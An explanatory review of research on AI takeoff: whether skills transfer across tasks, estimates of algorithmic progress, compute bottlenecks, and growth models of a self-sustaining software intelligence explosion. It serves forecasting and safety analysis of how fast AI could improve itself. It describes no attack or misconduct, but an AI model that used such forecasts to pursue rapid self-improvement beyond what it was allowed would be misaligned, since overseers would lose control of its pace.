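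These correlations could arise even if no ability helped any other. If you tested children aged five to fifteen on reading and running, the older ones would do better at both, but reading practice doesn't make anyone run faster. Similarly, newer AI models tend to use more computing power and do better on almost everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide range of model release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason.

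Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all.

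A second pattern in the scores is slight evidence for the contingent world. Once the common factor is removed from the data, some models, mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, stand out as good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. But this pattern was barely distinguishable from noise. Researchers also disagree about the number of common factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023, one of which found a single factor in language models while the other found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

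Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. A factor common to these benchmarks may not extend to work that is hard to turn into a test.

### Training on mathematics alone

To find out whether improving one ability improves another, researchers have to change the first and measure the second. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available language model, which they trained only on mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives average scores in percent.

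| Type of test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After rewards for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised all three averages, while imitation cut the third by more than half. About two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. But reinforcement learning also raised the code score from 29.7 to 40.6, while imitation lowered it from 29.7 to 21.9.

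Whether gains carry over also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every task.

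Cheng and colleagues attribute such results to a change in which strategies a model tries. If algebra works on the training problems and checking every case doesn't, the model will shift towards algebra. This helps on other problems that algebra can solve and hurts on puzzles that require checking every case. They compared solutions to 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But in about 13 percent of its attempts, the trained model used a strategy that the original had not used in any of its 16 attempts at that question.

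A loss of variety could matter for self-improvement, because an AI looking for a better algorithm might make thousands of attempts and keep only the best. In these experiments, the trained models most often solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. But on a task called BoxNet, which Qwen rarely solved at first, mathematics training raised its success rate both on the first attempt, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent, and within 1,024 attempts, from 34 to 51 percent.

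### Answers that a program can check

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. Conversations have no single right reply, so developers usually score replies with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which replies people prefer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how much gains on one kind of task carry over to the other. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the source of the prompts and the type of reward.

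| Test | Before training | Mathematics prompts, answers checked by a program | Chat prompts, replies scored by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers improved code as much as chat training did, but improved conversation less than half as much. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems, from a wide range of subjects, did not close this gap and scored only 30.3 on conversation. Using the reward model to score the mathematics solutions raised the conversation score only to 34.3. The best conversation results required both a reward model and open-ended prompts.

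Chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did, even though it used no reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but the models were small and another AI model judged the conversations. Because the training was short, it may also have brought out abilities the models already had rather than created new ones.

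Evidence about the most advanced systems is less controlled. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. They point to their first test of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. One round of results can't show that a gap is growing, but they plan to repeat the test with better models. Gains on checkable tasks could also carry over to open-ended ones while the gap grew. If scores on checkable tasks rose by 30 points a year and scores on open-ended tasks by 10, the gap would widen by 20 points a year, even if the gains on checkable tasks had caused all the gains on open-ended ones.

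### Why the theorems do not settle the matter

The no-free-lunch theorems don't predict which of these results to expect. The losses they require can all fall on problems that never come up in practice, so an AI can get better at mathematics, code and conversation together. The theorems also don't rule out practice in mathematics helping with code, which several of the results above show happening.

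The theorems also apply equally to both training methods that Huan and colleagues compared, so they can't explain why imitation made the model worse at conversation and reinforcement learning didn't. The explanation has to come from the data, the reward and what the model had learned before. Mathematics training might teach a model to check every step, which would help it write code, or to end every reply with a number, which would make its letters worse. Even if humans are specialised, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue, it is still an empirical question how many tasks a specialised skill can serve.

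Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not trained on, to see whether the scores follow the common factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. A more direct test for takeoff would be to train an AI only to improve algorithms, then have human experts judge its open-ended work in unrelated fields. Large gains there would support people who expect a narrow acceleration to become a broad one. If its algorithms kept improving but its other work did not, that would support those who expect the acceleration to stay narrow. Repeated tests like those Kapoor and colleagues plan could also provide evidence, as long as developers don't train their models specifically for that kind of work in the meantime.

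Even without any transfer, AI could improve in every field if developers collected data and designed training for each one separately. Epoch AI doubts that this approach has any limit in principle, but every gain would require money and effort. An AI that excelled at AI research could do much of this work, for example by designing training tasks. In fields such as medicine and management, though, it would often have to wait to see what happened to real patients and companies, so its abilities there would probably grow more slowly than its ability to improve algorithms.

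## How fast algorithms have improved, and whether they can improve without more hardware

People have been improving algorithms for decades, and their record gives some idea of how fast an AI could improve them. But they made almost all of this progress while their supply of chips was growing. A hard takeoff from better algorithms would have to happen with the chips already in place, so the record may be a poor guide to it.

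### Measuring the rate of progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how the training compute needed to reach it falls over time. In 2013 Katja Grace reviewed six areas of computing, including chess, factoring and logic puzzles, and found that the gains from better algorithms were often between 50 and 100 percent as large as those from better hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. By 2019 it had fallen by a factor of 44, which means efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown think this figure may greatly understate progress because it leaves out the work of reaching AlexNet's level of performance in the first place.

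The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023 and found that efficiency roughly tripled each year, improving about 22,000-fold in total. By comparison, better algorithms made software for linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources, nine times as fast over about twenty years.

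OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, and programmers now compete in the "NanoGPT speedrun" to train a small model of the same kind as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In a more recent analysis cited by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill estimates that the time needed to match GPT-2 on fixed hardware fell 707-fold in about seven years. On average, training became about two and a half times as fast each year, so the time halved roughly every nine months.

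Part of that gain came from getting the same chips to do more calculations per second, for example by storing numbers less precisely. The number of calculations needed fell by a factor of only 1.6 or 1.7 a year, or between 27 and 41 over seven years. Hans Gundlach, a researcher at MIT, found a similar rate but puts the total gain, measured as a fall in cost, at only about 75-fold. His *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* holds the training data and model size fixed, so it leaves out any gains from better data. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), gives a figure of 600-fold by comparing the $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with $73 now, but this includes gains from better chips as well as better algorithms.

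Estimates for the most recent models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how fast developers caught up with existing models from 2023 to 2025, and includes the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. After reviewing the literature, Epoch AI's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

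| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Whitfill, cited by METR | Time to match GPT-2 on fixed hardware, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold |

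These numbers are shaky. One method is to draw a line through the models that reached a given level with the least training compute, but there are often only a handful of them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models alone would give an implausibly large gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

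Statistical models use more data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the most chips also had the best software, the model can't properly separate the effects of the two, and Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Still, several different estimation methods suggest that efficiency improves severalfold a year, and they seem unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

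### Better data and larger training runs

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms are. Two other things could explain much of the gain.

One source of this progress is better data. Beren (2025) points out in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the older model Llama 2 probably knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts and the history of internet spam, subjects nobody tests models on. Developers have replaced much of the raw web text in their training data with filtered or machine-written text aimed at the skills that people do test, so a newer model can reach a given score with less training.

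Machine-written data can also make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, a small language model, learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and needed only 3 percent of the training compute. That looks like a thirtyfold gain, but training DistilBERT this way required training BERT first. The technique greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, which inflates estimates of how fast developers catch up, but an AI at the frontier has no better model to learn from.

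The other explanation is that some algorithms save more computing power in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They swapped components of a small modern Transformer, such as the rule for adjusting its weights, for older ones and measured how much more computing power the altered model needed to reach the same performance. Most swaps increased the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced. The measured figure at this scale was 7.9, so the improvements partly duplicated one another.

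They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold at a higher level of performance. Extending the trend to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. A further factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla scaling, a change made after researchers found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training data. The other changes counted in the study added a factor of 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. That is nearly twelve doublings, and the two changes that depend on scale, Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, account for more than ten of them, or 88 percent.

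### If the hardware stops growing

A single invention can look like years of steady progress if its advantage grows with scale. Suppose a new network design makes a small training run twice as efficient as the old design would, and the advantage doubles whenever training compute grows tenfold. A laboratory that expands its training runs tenfold each year will measure a 2-fold advantage in the first year, then 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold, even if its researchers discover nothing else. The advantage stops growing if the laboratory stops adding chips.

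For the same reason, the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers with one extra improvement. The series gets 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. An AI on fixed hardware would start from today's algorithms, so we can infer little about what it could achieve from a high rate of progress relative to LSTMs.

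Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which an AI's capabilities *C* depend on its algorithms *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With 100 units of compute, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capabilities from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. If AI worked this way, a software-only takeoff would soon stall, however brilliant the AI researchers were.

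The evidence for this kind of scale dependence is good but limited. Gundlach and colleagues extended their trend to more than 100,000 times the computing power they used to train their LSTMs. When they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25 percent, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the trend itself might not continue that far. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for the same effect in published results and found it negligible. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Controlled experiments are more convincing than a statistical fit to other people's results, so the effect is probably real, but its size at the frontier is uncertain.

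Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they knew that larger runs were coming. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would turn to getting more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. That would weaken the historical evidence somewhat, but it would not restore the old rate of progress, because researchers would lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. For this reason Davidson lowers his estimates of how much research would achieve on fixed hardware. Hernandez and Brown's measurement, which holds the level of performance constant, gives a doubling time of 16 months. Epoch AI's method, which doesn't, gives about nine months for image recognition.

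The NanoGPT speedrun is a small test of whether algorithms can improve on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time on the same eight chips from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain, or more than sixfold a year. METR sorted the records by the source of their ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work by another factor of 3, and the contributors' own inventions by a factor of only 1.6. The contributors were mostly catching up with research done elsewhere, and an AI already at the frontier could not improve that way.

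The inventions became more common, accounting for one of the first 20 records but a third of those set after January 2025. One of them, Muon, is a method for adjusting a network's weights, and it has since been used to train very large models, including Kimi K2. So a method people discover on eight chips can work on thousands. It is harder to tell how often this happens, because the contest doesn't record which ideas failed at larger scales.

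### Chips for testing ideas

A laboratory needs chips to test ideas as well as to train its final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a public model. Even short experiments can be costly. METR (2026) had AI agents look for improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, where a training run takes less than two minutes, and experiments still made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts. METR considers its set-up inefficient, so a better one could probably reduce this share.

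If AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers, would they also need millions of times as many experiments? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics to study this:

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

*F* is the effective amount of research, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is the labour of human and AI researchers. γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, it can't, and *F* approaches a ceiling as labour grows. If σ is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to *F* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

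The table gives the amount of research relative to today, when compute stays fixed and γ is one half.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

A millionfold increase in labour at most doubles the amount of research when σ is 0.5, but multiplies it by about 250,000 when σ is 2.

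*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power, which suggests that γ, the weight of compute, is about two-thirds when σ is 1. In that case, a thousand times as much labour produces only ten times as much research.

### Why the same data gave opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices companies made. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. σ is 2 if a company responds by using four times as much computing power per employee, and 0 if it keeps the amount per employee the same. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including staff numbers, wages, the cost of renting chips and the computing power used for training.

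Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the first version of the model, this gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers and computing power are good substitutes.

The second version assumes that what researchers need is experiments close in size to the best current models. It replaces *K* with:

*E* = *x* × (research compute / training compute)

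If research compute equals training compute, a laboratory can run one full-sized experiment. The factor *x* accounts for smaller experiments, so it is 1,000 if researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more experiments would produce no extra progress.

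The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If calculations become ten times cheaper but the largest models take a hundred times as many of them, a full-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Under the first version of the model, a company that spends a growing share of its budget on computing power is buying more of something that has become cheap. Under the second, it is paying for something that has become expensive, presumably because people can't replace it.

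We can't tell from the data which version is right, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the first version, the size of the share doesn't matter as long as it is constant. In the second, a constant share means that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose effect the model is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the share did change.

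The first estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. The paper describes the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but in this model the lower value implies a ceiling and the higher one does not.

### Whether experiments can get cheaper

Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. But the number grows only if the experiments can stay at the old level of quality. Suppose each experiment has to use 1 percent as much computing power as the laboratory's best model. When algorithms improve, the laboratory will use the gain to train a better model on the same chips, and each experiment will still take 1 percent of what that model takes, so the number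 of experiments won't change. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about their second version.

So a lot depends on whether small experiments are enough. Sometimes they are, as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 and the invention of Muon suggest. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite problem, that the most valuable inventions may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. AIs doing research might learn to predict large-scale results from small tests better than people can. In Whitfill and Wu's model, that would increase *x*, and the laboratory would in effect have more experiments without more chips.

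Davidson also points to the past ten years, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of experiments near the size of the largest models must therefore have fallen. If these experiments were a serious bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a strong argument against the idea that only large experiments matter. It is weaker if much of the measured progress came from running a few good algorithms at larger scales, since that progress could have continued while the discovery of new algorithms slowed.

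Even with a ceiling, research could go much faster than it does now. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that applied to AI research, with equal weight on both inputs, unlimited labour could speed up progress only five- or sixfold. Davidson finds this limit implausibly low. The manufacturing estimates cover changes in the number of workers, not in their ability, and in a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that making everyone in a laboratory as good as its best employee would speed up progress sixfold. The survey was small, and researchers may overrate the importance of talent, but an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers ought to achieve more than a staff of excellent human ones.

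Davidson thinks the ceiling is most likely thirty times the present speed or higher. At thirty times, a decade of progress would take four months if improvements got no harder to find. They probably would get harder to find, and progress would then slow down because labour could no longer speed it up.

People who disagree about bottlenecks can still give similar odds. Davidson puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, with no new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15 percent.

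### Data that would decide the question

Ho and Whitfill suggest the most direct test, which is to give researchers in a laboratory randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. If teams with a tenth of the usual budget found almost as many useful improvements, a shortage of chips would probably not hold AI researchers back much. The laboratory would also need to test some of the improvements at full size, because they would have to work in large training runs.

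Cunningham and colleagues propose varying the amount of labour as well, which they note would be cheaper with AI agents than with people. A laboratory could give its agents ten times as much work on the same chips, then a hundred times, and see when the extra effort stops helping. The cheapest option they suggest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would only be opinions, but from people who make this choice regularly.

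AI companies already have other useful data. Their figures for the computing power used in experiments each year would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study. Measurements of the same algorithms at several scales would show how much of past progress needed larger training runs. Separate experiments on training data would also help, because an AI might be able to produce better data without many more chips. Outsiders can do some of this work with small models, but testing whether an improvement still helps at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

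## Whether the feedback loop could sustain itself

Even if a chip shortage slowed AI researchers down, AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or hardware. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration and study it with a growth model that is older than modern AI.

### Adding AI researchers to a growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Ord gives its central equation as:

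d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, shows how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is 0.6, they make progress about one and a half times as fast. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found in many industries. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

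growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, for example, the rate halves when algorithms become four times as efficient. Human researchers can keep growth steady only if their number increases.

AI researchers become more numerous whenever efficiency improves, because *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the computing power that runs them. Putting this into the equation gives:

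growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

If the number of chips is fixed, *C* stays the same, and the exponent λ − β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. It speeds up if λ is larger than β, because each improvement raises the growth rate, and slows down if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to software research. In the simplest case, where λ is 1, the Jones equation makes *A*^β grow in proportion to cumulative research effort, so *A* doubles 1/β times each time that effort doubles. If β is 0.5, efficiency (*A*) doubles twice, and *r* is 2. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

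If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that hardware is fixed and the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 511 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 38 months |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 20 months |

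When *r* is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, so the model reaches infinity shortly after the thousandfold gain. When *r* is 1.2, progress also accelerates, but a thousandfold gain takes more than three years, which is too slow for a hard takeoff. The starting speed matters as much as *r*. If the first doubling took 11 days instead of six months, all the times in the table would be about one-sixteenth as long, and an *r* of 1.2 would produce a thousandfold gain in about ten weeks.

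### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Across algorithms of all kinds, the median efficiency gain on large problems was about 28 percent a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by roughly 7 percent a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, present this rough figure alongside Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields.

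| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but it is uncertain, with a 5th-to-95th-percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because better training methods also make models more capable, and these gains combine with those from better ways of using a finished model. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where the amount of hardware stops growing.

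Davidson and Tom Houlden went through these adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They count an improvement as a doubling of software when it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
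| Developers get more out of a model after its initial training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy discoveries that come with bigger hardware | 1.7 |
| Developers use up some improvements before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

The paper's final range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It puts the chance that *r* starts above 1 at about 60 percent.

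The median depends heavily on judgement. The first adjustment doubles *r*, which is a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If we use 1.7 and leave the other steps alone, the final estimate is almost exactly 1. So the historical record makes self-sustaining acceleration plausible, but we can't tell from it whether *r* for AI research is above or below 1.

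### The limits of parallel work

The table of doubling times assumed that a million researchers make progress a million times as fast as one. In reality they would duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. Forethought uses a λ of 0.6 for this. It also gives labour only half the weight in research, since experiments need computing power too. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 gives *p* = 0.3, which means that doubling the number of AI researchers speeds up progress by only about 23 percent. Each doubling of software then takes this many times as long as the last:

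2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))

The dividing line is still at *r* = 1, but progress speeds up or slows down more gradually. When *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes 90 percent as long as the one before, and modeled progress becomes infinite after five years instead of 20 months. When *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 6, 7.4 and 9.1 months instead of 6, 12 and 24. A process that eventually dies down could therefore stay fast for longer.

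This comparison holds *r* fixed, which is reasonable if the estimate comes from human researchers who already duplicated some of each other's work. But copies of one AI may think more alike than people do, and so duplicate more. If that halved *p* while ideas got harder to find at the same rate, *r* would also halve, and an *r* of 2 would fall to the dividing line of 1.

An AI that thinks faster avoids some of this waste. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. In its model, having more researchers speeds up progress 2.8-fold and having faster ones speeds it up 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. Progress would therefore accelerate more if the AIs used some of each improvement to think faster instead of only to run more copies.

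The Jones equation may still overestimate the progress of very large teams, because it sets no ceiling on what extra researchers can add. With a λ of 0.6, ten thousand agents would make progress about 250 times as fast as one. In Lambert's example, where a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, they would be less than ten times as fast. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a follow-up in which Naam also argues that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. If Lambert's ceiling applied, adding copies would eventually stop helping, and further acceleration would have to come from AIs that think faster or better.

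### How fast and how far software might go

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different inputs to forecast what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. They assumed that software currently doubles every three months and that full automation would immediately speed up its progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. At the median, the first doubling would take about 11 days. They also assumed that software can improve only up to some limit, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it.

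If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after software has completed only a sixth of the doublings between its starting point and the limit. Progress then slows, but from a very high speed. How much software improves before progress returns to an ordinary pace depends on how far away the limit is.

Davidson and Houlden put the limit on efficiency between a millionfold and 10¹⁶-fold above the first fully automated AI researchers. They reason that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, while training such an AI might take 10²⁸, so matching the efficiency of human learning would be about a ten-thousandfold gain. They then add at least another ten thousandfold because people can't learn for thousands of years, spend much of their time on irrelevant subjects, and have brains that evolution had to fit into a body. They admit that this involves a lot of guesswork. Gains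 of this size would also be far larger than any on record, since the biggest gain in training efficiency they cite is about a hundredfold in three years, for GPT-2.

Their results are measured in years of AI progress at the recent rate, which includes progress from adding chips. Developers' effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress means about a thousandfold increase.

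| Progress from software alone | Chance of it within a year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These chances apply only if AI takes over all the work and nobody slows it down. For comparison, ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, came three years after ChatGPT's first model. A similar gain in one year, starting from AI that already matches the best human researchers, could well be a hard takeoff. Davidson and Houlden expect such a gain to produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many fields. But they doubt that one year could bring thirty years of progress without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

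They also tested the objection that each new model takes months to train. In this version, training has to become twice as fast whenever software progress does, which uses up some of the improvements. In a typical accelerating run, the pace of progress would double after about six doublings of software instead of five. The chance of getting at least three years of progress in one year barely changed. This result assumes that developers can keep shortening their training runs for as long as progress accelerates.

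### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that AI has taken over the research. They ask whether AI's present contribution is strong enough to sustain acceleration, which it is if:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity. The first is equivalent to *r*, except that research effort includes computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues set this elasticity to 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

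For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, so that the next doubling of efficiency comes at least as soon as the last. Each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15 percent. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

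There is very little evidence on how much each point adds to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. By this estimate, the loop is about 60 percent as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself.

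Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs inputs other than labour, so a researcher who works four times as fast doesn't produce four times as much progress.

But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.2 times as productive as they were at the start, and the next eight made them four times as productive. Each early point would then have raised productivity by about 2 percent and each later point by about 16 percent, so the loop would already have passed the threshold.

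The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and an effect of 9 percent would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. The calculation helps identify which measurements matter, but its inputs are too rough to show that the loop is below the threshold.

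### Naam's calculation and its critics

Naam uses the same model for his chart of the loop's strength but concludes that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. With the threshold at 15 percent, that is a gain of 1.5 to 3 percent for each point of capability.

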